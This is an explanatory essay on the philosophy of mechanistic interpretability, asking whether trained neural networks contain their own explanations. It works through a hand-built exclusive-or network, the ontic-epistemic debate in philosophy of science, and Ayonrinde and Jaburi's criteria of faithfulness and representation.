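# Do Trained Neural Networks Contain Explanations? The Ontic View of Interpretability and Its Critics

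## What it would mean for a network to contain an explanation

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some researchers think a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which their work uncovers. Others think researchers create the explanations, and that several can be equally good. This disagreement matters in practice when two accounts of the same network conflict, because at least one must be wrong if there is a single explanation to find, but otherwise both may be acceptable.

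### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the results and applies a simple formula to the sum. The fixed numbers are the network's weights, which stay the same for every input (the term here also covers any constant that a unit adds to its sum). The number a unit outputs is its activation, which changes with the network's input. Units usually sit in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as the inputs to the next, until the last layer gives the network's output, such as the name of an object in a photograph or the next word of a text.

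Nobody chooses the weights of a large network by hand. Developers choose an arrangement of units, a set of examples and a formula that measures the network's error on those examples, and a computer then adjusts the weights to bring the error down. In the notation that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, use, one step of this training is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

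Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for a small step size. The computer starts from random weights and repeats the step many times. The resulting network may play Go, although no line of the training code describes a good move. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

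This ignorance is peculiar because researchers can record every weight and activation in the network. The obstacle, as Simon and colleagues point out, is its complexity. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) described the same situation earlier. In fewer than 100 lines of code that students can understand, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the programmer has millions of weights and can calculate anything from them, but cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. Researchers have learned a good deal about trained networks since 2019, but having the weights is still not the same as understanding them, as even a very small network can show.

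### An example worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. It has two units in the middle, h1 and h2, and one output unit. The function step(x) gives 1 when x is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise.

h1 = step(a + b − 0.5)

h2 = step(a + b − 1.5)

output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

There are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour of the network fits in a table.

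| a | b | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive-or. The activation of h1 is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so h1 can be read as the logical function OR. The activation of h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so h2 can be read as AND. The output unit gives 1 when OR holds and AND does not.

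On this reading, OR and AND are the network's features. A feature is a variable that, according to a researcher, the network computes with; in a language model it might be "this text is French". A feature may lie in a single unit, as here, or in a pattern across many units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that high-level concepts need not line up with single units, although they also traced the workings of language models unit by unit. A circuit is a part of the network, with its connections, that carries out a particular task. In the example, the circuit for exclusive-or is the whole network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic say they first search for features, then describe the circuits through which the features interact.

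The table does not show that the network uses h2. Suppose the network had another unit, h3 = step(a − 0.5), and the output unit multiplied its activation by 0. Then h3 would match input a perfectly but have no effect on the output. Researchers use interventions to test whether a unit affects the output. They set its activation to a chosen value, often the value it takes on another input, and observe how the output changes.

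When the network receives the input (1,1), h1 and h2 are both 1, and the output is 0. Under the input (1,0), h2 would have been 0. Suppose a researcher copies that 0 into h2 and leaves everything else as it was. The output unit then computes step(1 − 0 − 0.5) = step(0.5), and the output flips from 0 to 1. The reading of h2 as AND predicts this flip, because OR still holds and AND no longer does. If the researcher did the same with h3, the output would not change.

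The question of why the network gives 0 for (1,1) now has two quite different answers. One is the full arithmetic. The sum 1 + 1 − 0.5 is 1.5, so h1 is 1; the sum 1 + 1 − 1.5 is 0.5, so h2 is 1; and 1 − 1 − 0.5 is −0.5, so the output is 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the view that trained networks contain explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they call such a trace the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, and it is accurate because it is a formal proof of the output.

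The other answer is that the network gives 1 when at least one input is on but not both, and here both are on. This covers all four inputs, while the trace covers only one. It also leaves out details that don't affect the output. The 0.5 in the formula for h1 could be 0.2 or 0.9 and the table would be the same, but the trace gives the 0.5 as much prominence as everything else. With three units the advantage is small. In a language model with billions of weights, the trace for a single word can contain billions of operations, and it does little to explain the next word.

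The dispute is about explanations like the short one, in terms of OR and AND. Every network has a trace, even one with random weights, so the thesis would be trivially true if "containing an explanation" meant only that the trace exists.

### Goal, algorithm and implementation

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr gave researchers a standard way to sort such answers into three levels. His example is a cash register. At the level of the goal, the register adds because the rules of shopping require it: buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods doesn't change the bill. At the level of the algorithm, it represents prices as ordinary numerals and carries a digit when a column exceeds 9. At the level of the implementation, wires and transistors carry out these steps. A child with a pencil may follow the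 same algorithm with entirely different hardware.

For the small network, the goal is exclusive-or, the algorithm is "OR but not AND", and the implementation is the weights and the arithmetic, together with whatever machine performs it. The levels constrain each other only loosely, and Marr stresses that several algorithms can usually carry out the same process. For example, a second network could replace the middle units with g1 = step(a − b − 0.5) and g2 = step(b − a − 0.5), and compute the output as step(g1 + g2 − 0.5). Here g1 detects a without b, and g2 detects b without a. The two networks give the same outputs for all four inputs, so they can be told apart only by looking inside them. On the input (1,1), h1 and h2 are both 1, while g1 and g2 are both 0.

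Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers know essentially everything about a network at the level of implementation, but that the explanations they want lie at higher levels. Reaching those levels takes interpretation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without interpretation, the only "algorithm" anyone can name for a trained network is the sequence of arithmetic operations from input to output, which is the trace again.

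Some of a network's behaviour can be explained well by its training goal alone. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Their explanation, which did not require examining the model's weights, is that training had shaped the model to predict text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29. An explanation contained in the network itself would also have to identify which internal steps lead to the wrong count.

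### Networks that nobody designed

The exclusive-or network is easy to explain because its designer chose OR and AND first, then picked weights to implement them. The same can be true of a larger network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write out the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Only about 4% of the weights were nonzero. The researchers then gave two language models the weights and the rules of the game and asked for the program behind the network, with instructions not to run the network. Both models produced code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In both models' accounts, two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

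In a trained network that Goworek and colleagues used for comparison, nearly all the weights were nonzero, and most were small. When they gave Astra the raw weights of networks they had trained on new games, about seventeen thousand per network, it recovered the board layout but mostly missed how the game worked. It found the nine holes in a Whac-A-Mole network and named the game in all three runs. But it said the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose a particular action to hit the mole.

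Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, saw much the same with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude's local calculations were accurate. For a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, it found that the outputs fall into two groups, which are in fact the vehicles and the animals. When Ahmed reordered the classes, Claude found the groups in their new places but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs.

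Both studies are small, and many of their results rest on a few runs. The models also had only the weights to work from, whereas interpretability researchers routinely run their networks and intervene on them. The failures may therefore reflect the method more than the networks. They still count against the idea that anyone patient enough to read through a list of a network's weights would come to understand the network.

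### Three claims that can come apart

The statement that a network contains an explanation combines three separate claims. The existence claim is that a trained network's behaviour comes from internal structure, and that a description of this structure can be shorter than a list of every weight. The uniqueness claim is that only one description of the structure is correct, regardless of who is looking or why. The intelligibility claim is that people can understand that description, given time and help.

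The existence claim is the most modest. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) says it is reasonable to assume that some description more compressed than all the weights and activity values can be found, though a satisfying one is not guaranteed. Lillicrap and Kording are less hopeful about how much shorter it could be. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact set of rules for Go. A network that recognises everyday objects has to reflect many particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle yields them.

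A network can contain more than one explanation. For example, two descriptions of the exclusive-or network fit all four input combinations. In one, h1 computes OR and h2 computes AND. In the other, the two units together count how many inputs are on. Both units are 0 when no input is on, only h1 is 1 when one input is on, and both are 1 when two are on. The output unit is then 1 only when the count is one.

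An intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. If we run the network on (0,0) but set h2 to the value it takes on (1,1), then h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, a combination that no input produces. The output is step(0 − 1 − 0.5), which is 0. The OR-and-AND description predicts this output, because OR is false. The counting description makes no prediction, because the combination doesn't represent any number. A researcher who wants an explanation to cover every possible intervention will therefore prefer the OR-and-AND description, but one who cares only about the states that real inputs produce has no such reason to prefer it. Anyone who claims that the network contains a unique explanation needs a reason for choosing between the descriptions that doesn't depend on what the researcher wants.

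Uniqueness does not guarantee intelligibility. A network's only correct description might be far too long for anyone to take in, or might rely on concepts that no person could acquire. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers could compress networks for a standard image-recognition test from millions of adjustable numbers to about 100,000, but not readily further. They add that even the compressed versions are not understandable to humans in any meaningful sense, though they allow that a more capable future intelligence might understand a network that people never could.

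Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A theorem can establish whether a set of criteria picks out a single description without showing whether anyone could understand it. A test with human subjects can show that people understand an explanation, even if that explanation is wrong about the network. It is therefore best to consider each kind of evidence separately: philosophical argument, theorems, controlled experiments, small networks that researchers have taken apart completely, large language models, and studies of human understanding.

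Whether a network can contain an explanation depends on what an explanation is. On the ontic conception, an explanation is something in the world, usually a causal structure, rather than a text or model about it. On the epistemic conception, an explanation is a representation, such as an argument, model or diagram, that gives someone understanding.

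## Whether explanations are things in the world or descriptions of it

People use "explanation" to mean a lecture, a formula or a cause. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1970s about which use is basic. They developed their positions using examples like tides, burst pipes and nerve cells, long before anyone applied those positions to trained neural networks.

### Explanations as arguments

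In the middle of the twentieth century the leading view was Carl Hempel's, on which an explanation is an argument. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gave its form:

L1, L2, …, Lr

C1, C2, …, Ck

Therefore, E

The Ls are general laws, the Cs state particular facts, and E describes the event that needs explaining. One of Hempel's examples is a lid that comes loose. If the lid is metal and the jar is glass, the laws might include that metal expands more than glass when heated, and the particular facts might include that somebody ran hot water over the jar. Together they entail that the lid loosens, so anyone who knew them beforehand could have expected it.

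Everything in this scheme is a sentence. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) defined even the thing to be explained as the sentence describing a phenomenon, rather than the phenomenon itself. Hempel required the premises to be true, but a valid argument with true premises can still explain nothing. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver, 2014) describes several ways this happens. Men who take birth control pills do not become pregnant, so it follows that a particular man who takes them will not become pregnant, although the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, a spectator can predict the start of a ball game from the national anthem, but the anthem does not cause the game to start. Craver argues that nothing in the form of these arguments distinguishes them from real explanations, and that the difference lies in what causes what.

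Chance events caused a different problem. Hempel accepted explanations that rest on statistical laws, but only if the laws made the event probable. A radioactive atom can decay even when a known statistical law made its decay very unlikely. Salmon, a main participant in the debate, reports Peter Railton's response in his history of it, *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*. Railton concluded that Hempel had combined the requirement that a law cover the event with the requirement that somebody could have expected it, and that the two can conflict. He kept only the first.

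### Coffa, Mellor and Salmon

Wesley Salmon credits two articles, by D. H. Mellor in 1976 and Alberto Coffa in 1977, with showing him that philosophers had three ideas of what an explanation of an event does. The epistemic conception, which Coffa found in Hempel, is that it shows the event was to be expected. The modal conception, which Mellor held, is that it shows the event had to happen. The ontic conception, which Coffa and Salmon preferred, is that it shows how the event fits into patterns, often causal, that exist in the world whether or not anyone knows of them.

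In a world without chance the three conceptions largely agree, because an event that the laws make inevitable is also one that a well-informed person could expect. They disagree about the unlikely decay, which did not have to happen and which nobody should have expected. Only the ontic conception allows an explanation of it, because it fits an objective statistical pattern. Mellor tried to save the modal conception by letting necessity come in degrees. Salmon objected that measuring these degrees would require an arbitrary choice of initial probabilities.

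A 1965 essay by Hempel contains both ideas, which surprised Salmon. It describes explanation near the beginning as an argument that the phenomenon was to be expected, and about 150 pages later as showing that phenomena fit into a network of laws. Salmon suspected that Hempel had not noticed the difference.

Salmon was not entirely consistent either. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, quotes a passage in which Salmon accepts two ways of stating the ontic conception. In the strong sense of "ontic", an explanation is whatever produced the fact in question, whether or not anyone describes it. In the weak sense, an explanation is a description of what produced the fact, and it explains only if it is right about the causes.

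In *Representing and Explaining*, Bokulich separates the question of how explanations work, for example by deducing a result from laws or by tracing its causes, from the question of what explanations are. Salmon's scheme blurred the two. Someone can believe that good explanations trace causes and that every explanation is a representation, as many do, so evidence that science looks for causes does not by itself favour the strong ontic sense.

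### Craver's case for mechanisms

The dispute appeared to be over after Salmon's work, but it started again this century among philosophers of mechanistic explanation, as Gim recounts in *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited*. A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon. In a standard example, sodium and potassium ions flow across a nerve cell's membrane and produce an action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which the cell signals.

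Craver distinguishes four ways of talking about what explains the action potential. A teacher called Jon explains it to a class, a mathematical model explains it, Jon's mental picture explains it in the sense that Jon understands it, and the flow of ions explains it. To test whether these are different senses of "explain", Craver joins the subjects in one sentence. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" sounds wrong because Jon teaches people about the action potential, while the flow of ions produces it. Of the four, only the flow of ions would exist if no one had ever thought about nerve cells, and it is an explanation in the strong ontic sense. Craver calls such explanations "full-bodied things", and it makes no sense to describe them as true, false, good or bad.

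One argument for taking this sense seriously is that people naturally say that some phenomena have explanations nobody has discovered, and that even phenomena too complex for anyone ever to understand have explanations. Craver thinks such remarks are awkward or nonsensical if every explanation is a representation. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Hempel can accept these remarks too if an explanation is an argument that would make the event expectable, whether or not anyone has formulated it. This reply, from the philosopher Ken Aizawa, appears in a footnote in the same chapter. Mathematicians likewise say that a theorem has a proof nobody has found, without thinking of proofs as physical objects.

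Craver argues more convincingly that a description can be neat and accurate and still not explain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane as its voltage changes. The equations fit the measurements well but did not explain how the membrane changes, as Hodgkin and Huxley acknowledged. To explain that, researchers had to discover channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. Nothing in the mathematics shows that the equations are incomplete, so finding the gap requires comparing them with what is in the cell.

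Trained networks already figured in this debate as a model of how people understand things. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that to understand something is to activate a stored pattern, or prototype, in the brain's neural network. Craver replies with the example of a man called Ike. A friend who recognises Ike in a crowd activates a pattern that includes his gang, schooling, weight and guitar. The gang may help to explain why Ike is a bookie and the guitar probably does not, but recognition activates both. To tell which features explain Ike's job, the friend needs to know something about causes.

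Craver also holds that an explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. He cites research by Mary Hegarty and colleagues in which people could not follow mechanisms with more than a handful of parts. A large network could therefore have an explanation in the strong sense even if the intelligibility claim were false of it.

### The case that only representations explain

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen took the opposite position in 2005, holding that explaining is a mental activity in which scientists work with representations of mechanisms. Wright and van Eck (2018) developed this side of the debate in the most detail in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*.

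Wright and van Eck first criticize the argument from ordinary speech. They accept that "explanation" has several senses, but deny that this makes any of them ontic, let alone that it makes an ontic sense basic. In a comparison they take from Arthur Collins, a cause explains an event in the way that a key opens a door, in that a person uses it to do so.

They also borrow an example from David-Hillel Ruben. Suppose that a hurricane explains a loss of life, and that the hurricane is the event *The Times* reported on Tuesday. It should follow that the event *The Times* reported on Tuesday explains the loss of life, but this sounds false. Yet the hurricane causes the deaths however anyone refers to it. Explanation therefore seems to depend on how an event is described, while causation does not. A defender of the ontic conception can insist that the sentence about *The Times* is true and only unhelpful,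 but then has to say why an explanation need not be helpful.

Wright and van Eck's second argument concerns generality. Defenders of the strong sense mostly give examples of single events, such as a frozen radiator bursting or a photon setting off a detector. Scientists usually want to explain a class of events, such as cases of heart disease. The explanation of heart disease is not located in any one patient, and a class of hearts cannot cause anything. An explanation that is a particular cause will therefore seldom be of scientific interest, while a general explanation is not a thing with causal powers. Wright and van Eck allow that a defender might escape by counting general causal relations as part of the world, though they suspect this would create other problems. Craver does intend "ontic structure" to include laws and symmetries, so the dilemma is mainly a problem for versions of the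 view that allow only single causes.

In the exclusive-or network described earlier, a run on the input (1,1) is a single event, which the arithmetic trace records, while the short explanation in terms of OR and AND covers every input. Wright and van Eck would conclude that the short explanation must be a representation. A defender of the ontic conception could fairly answer that the weights are the same in every run and are as real as any single run. But this answer locates the explanation in the whole set of weights, which researchers already have before they start looking for an explanation.

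Craver writes that a theory of explanation should distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Bokulich objects that if explanations are causes, the theory should also have to distinguish good causes from bad ones. Bokulich points out that this is incoherent by Craver's own standards, because he holds that ontic explanations are neither good nor bad. Bokulich also notes that everything in the universe would be an explanation, because everything is responsible for something, however trivial.

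Her positive argument comes from scientific practice, and her best example is water. Chemists have proposed hundreds of models of it. Some treat water as a continuous fluid, some as balls joined by sticks, and some as a quantum system. No single model accounts for all of water's known properties. Chemists use rigid models, with the atoms in fixed positions, to explain how strongly water responds to an electric field, but they need models whose bonds can stretch and bend to explain its vibrations.

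Bokulich examines a 2014 model by Saeed Izadi, Alexey Onufriev and a colleague that represents a water molecule by three point charges. The chemists put the charges wherever they best reproduced the electric field around the molecule, rather than on the atoms, the obvious place. They then compared models on six properties of liquid water. Models whose charge distribution came closer to quantum-mechanical calculations did poorly, so within a framework of three rigid charges, making one feature more realistic could make the results worse.

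Bokulich concludes that scientists explain a phenomenon as they have chosen to represent it, and that the choice depends on their question. Some philosophers argue similarly that one neural network can have several explanations. But the water example doesn't show that scientists can choose freely. Bokulich argues that the new model works because it captures the molecule's actual distribution of charge, a key cause of water's peculiar behaviour. She regards explanation as a success term and accepts ontic constraints, her name for the limits the world places on which representations will work.

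### Illari's proposal and the reply to it

In 2013 Phyllis Illari suggested that the two sides should stop arguing about what explanations are and ask what makes them good. She proposed that a good mechanistic explanation must describe the mechanism that really produces the phenomenon (the ontic constraint) and do so in a form that people can understand and use (the epistemic constraint). Hodgkin and Huxley's equations alone would fail the ontic constraint, and a list of every molecule in the nerve cell would fail the epistemic one.

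Wright and van Eck welcome the change of question but deny that it is neutral between the two sides. They argue that only a representation can meet or fail a constraint, so anyone who accepts Illari's proposal accepts that explanations are representations, as the epistemic side had said from the start. They add that the ontic constraint amounts to little more than the truism that explanations should be accurate. Bokulich agrees that the proposal, strictly speaking, rejects the ontic conception as Craver defined it.

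This reply seems right about the definition, because if the mechanism itself were the explanation, there would be nothing to evaluate. The charge of truism is less convincing. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations described the currents accurately but left out the channels. The ontic constraint therefore requires accuracy about both the behaviour and the parts that produce it, and many models that are accurate about the behaviour don't meet it.

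Philosophers also dispute which constraint comes first. Craver holds that representations carry explanatory information only when they describe the ontic explanation. Van Eck replies that researchers must discover a mechanism before they can describe it, and that discovery depends on evidence and inference. Researchers do have to work in that order, but their explanation is still correct only if the mechanism is as they describe it.

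### What this means for a neural network

Several philosophers have recently applied mechanistic explanation to artificial intelligence. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that AI researchers should adopt the strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms, because piecemeal explanations do not show how a trained system works as a whole. In Marcin Rabiza's account, researchers break the behaviour down into operations, find the units, layers or circuits that carry them out, and put the pieces back together. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner recommend interventions on a network's internal states over methods that find only correlations. All of this work is compatible with the view that explanations are representations, provided that they describe the network's parts accurately.

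In the strong sense, the network contains an explanation of its behaviour, but so does any machine. The gears and wires of a cash register produce its totals, so the cash register contains an explanation too. So does a network with random weights. A cause need not have a short description, so the strong sense does not support the existence claim. It does not support the uniqueness claim either, because people can correctly describe the same set of weights in many ways.

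In the weak sense, an explanation should mention only parts that the network has and that help to produce the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's use of "ontic" is closer to this. The requirement has to allow for idealisation. Craver, for example, allows a model to treat a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder if this helps to bring out something true about how the fibre works. Even so, the requirement rules out some explanations of the exclusive-or network that fit its outputs perfectly.

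One such explanation is that the network has a detector for "a without b" and another for "b without a", and outputs 1 when either is on. This matches all four rows of the table. But the network's two middle units have the same activations for (1,0) as for (0,1), so neither unit can detect only one of these cases. The explanation is true of the second network in that example, which uses different middle units, but false of the first. The demand also excludes any explanation that relies on the idle unit h3, which has no more effect on the output than a smoker's yellow fingers have on lung cancer.

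The OR-and-AND explanation and the counting explanation both meet the requirement to mention only real parts, because they refer to the same two units, which are real and affect the output. They differ only over combinations of activations that no input produces, and the requirement doesn't determine whether an explanation has to cover these.

It is also harder to say what counts as a real part in a large network than in a nerve cell. An ion channel has a physical boundary, and a unit is defined by the network's design, but a feature may be a pattern across thousands of units, and researchers can define as many such patterns as they like. They can partly test whether a pattern is a working part by changing it and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. How strict this test should be and how many rival explanations can pass it are mathematical and experimental questions.

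Conceptual argument can therefore settle what a claim about a network means, including that having causes is different from having a short description and that matching the outputs is not enough to explain them. But it cannot show whether a particular trained network has parts that allow a short description, or whether anyone could understand that description. Hodgkin and Huxley knew in 1952 that their equations left something out, but researchers had to study the membrane to find the channels.

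## The argument that trained networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which handles new inputs well has internal structure for researchers to find. Their thesis, the Explanatory View, is that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, which gives predictions without reasons. An investor who gets a stock tip from an oracle can judge it only by how often past tips have made money. If the investor could see the reasons behind the tip, they could check whether those reasons had anything to do with the company.

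Their main argument starts from the fact that networks generalise. A second one, in an appendix, adapts a well-known argument for believing in electrons.

### From generalisation to structure

A network generalises when it gives correct outputs for inputs outside its training data. Suppose a network learns to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by training on 3,000 of the 10,000 ordered pairs, and then adds the other 7,000 correctly. A stored list of 3,000 answers would not help with the rest, so the weights must do something that also works for unfamiliar pairs.

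Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reasoning about such cases has four steps:

1. The world contains regularities, and training data drawn from the world inherit them.
2. Regularities make shorter descriptions possible. A long record of a pendulum's positions, for example, reduces to one equation and the starting conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore equate structure with compressibility: a system has structure if the process behind the observations takes fewer bits to state than the observations do.
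3. A network generalises to the extent that it has learned or approximated the regularities in its data, and as it learns them, structure forms inside it.
4. A good explanation of the network exposes that structure.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third, from the compressibility of the data to structure in the network, is less secure because a network can be a compressed version of its training data without being compressible itself. Zipping a document shortens it by removing repetition, which leaves a file that is very hard to shorten further. Similarly, a language model may need all of its billions of weights to capture the regularities of language.

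The best reply is that trained networks are less compact than the objection assumes. Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers have compressed image-recognition networks considerably. That is enough for the existence claim, but the compressed networks are still far from an explanation in terms of features.

A network whose behaviour is easy to describe may also produce that behaviour in a complicated way. "It adds" describes the network's answers for all 10,000 pairs in the example, but the network might compute them with hundreds of overlapping tricks, such as one for numbers ending in 0 and another for doubles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge in a footnote that models may have memorised some answers or may use "bags of faulty heuristics", and that the explanation of such a model need not be an interesting explanation of how it generalises. They claim only that at least some models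 have learned genuine algorithms.

Proponents could add that a collection of heuristics is structure too. A list of 300 tricks is much shorter than a list of a million weights, and an accurate account of the network would list the tricks. This protects the claim that the network contains an explanation, but it makes the argument less informative. A network could generalise by using either a neat algorithm or a long list of tricks, so researchers have to look inside to find out which it contains.

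### Ur-explanations and faithfulness

If a network contains structure, an explanation can be right or wrong about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the internal structures the model has learned. An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations. For example, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network trained only to classify photographs, and found that it had learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies, and used these to detect cars. The ur-explanation of why it labels a photograph "car" would include these detectors and how the network combines them.

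A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Nobody has a copy of the ur-explanation to check against, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a definition in terms of activations. Let xᵢ be the model's activations at layer i, and let sᵢ be the activations that the explanation predicts there. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M, over a distribution of inputs D, to the extent that

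sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i, for inputs from D

Behavioural faithfulness is weaker because it requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. The exclusive-or network from earlier shows the difference. The table compares the activations of its two middle units with the predictions of two explanations, both of which give the right output for all four inputs.

| Input (a, b) | Actual h1, h2 | Predicted by "OR" and "AND" | Predicted by "a without b" and "b without a" |
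|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The OR-and-AND explanation and its rival are equally faithful to the network's behaviour, but only the OR-and-AND explanation is faithful to the steps that produce it. It matches all eight activations, while its rival matches four.

Scoring is easy here because each unit is either 0 or 1. In a language model, a layer's activations may be thousands of decimal numbers, while the explanation mentions a feature such as "this text is French". The definition does not specify which numbers correspond to that feature or how close they must be to count as a match, so somebody has to decide both.

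A more serious difficulty is that the full arithmetic trace gets a perfect score for faithfulness, because it lists the activations themselves and so sᵢ equals xᵢ at every layer. Faithfulness therefore cannot be the only goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this and ask for explanations that are also compact and useful, but brevity is not part of their definition.

Ayonrinde later helped to combine the two requirements. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use the principle of minimum description length, which ranks hypotheses by the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data. In simplified notation, they split the cost of describing a model M by means of an explanation E into two parts:

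L(E) + L(M | E)

The first term is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it. The full trace needs no corrections but is enormously long. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is very short, but the corrections must then supply all of the behaviour. Because researchers have complete access to the network, Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation whose error stays below a threshold that the user sets, instead of simply minimising the sum.

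This deals with the trace, but it somewhat weakens the idea that the network alone determines the target. The user chooses the threshold, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that the length of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and abilities. They also doubt that layers are the right units of comparison. Developers can often spread the same computation over more layers or fit it into fewer, and researchers have found circuits that cross layers. A three-step explanation could be correct about a network that carries out those steps over five layers, but it is unclear how the 2025 definition would score it.

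### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Simon and colleagues note that these researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation is mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

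A model-level explanation explains the network, not the software around it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A chatbot adds a procedure for picking the next piece and may add tools such as web search, so an explanation of its answers may have to cover more than the network.

An ontic explanation refers to things that exist. Suppose someone claims that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes the fall step by step, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist. By contrast, "the cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.

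The causal-mechanistic condition requires a continuous chain from cause to effect, so it rules out the cube explanation. It also rules out explanations that only cite a law. Hempel would accept that a metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. Finally, in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they call an explanation falsifiable if it yields testable predictions.

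These conditions determine what kind of explanation something is but don't measure how good it is. The arithmetic trace appears to meet all four, since it concerns the model, refers to real activations, leaves no gaps, and can be checked by anyone who repeats the calculation.

One objection to the causal condition comes from *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, in which Buijsman argues that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, and that explanations of them are therefore not causal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe networks as mathematical objects, but they can reply that a network running on a computer is a physical process too, in which changing one activation changes later ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by treating the network, together with a distribution of inputs, as a causal model whose variables are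 the activations. Every intervention then has a definite result, which is enough to satisfy the causal condition.

### When an activation represents something

The ontic condition raises the question of how to tell whether a feature is really in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher first has to know what counts as representing a word as a verb.

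Harding's first criterion is that the activations must carry information about the property. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property off the activations. The second criterion is that the model must use that information to perform its task, so removing it should lower the model's performance. The third is that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If a researcher inserts the pattern for a verb while the model is processing a noun, the model should treat the noun as a verb.

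In the exclusive-or network, h2 passes all three tests for the property "both inputs are on". Its activation matches the property, the network gives the wrong output without it, and copying a 0 into h2 on the input (1,1) makes the network respond as if only one input were on. The idle unit h3 carries perfect information about input a but fails the test of use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises the same issue in large models, where probing alone can show that a feature is readable from the activations but not that the model uses it.

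Other philosophers have criticised the third criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it. The 2025 paper also objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task, which makes claims about representation less general. Under these criteria, the same activations might represent whether a noun is plural for one task but not for another.

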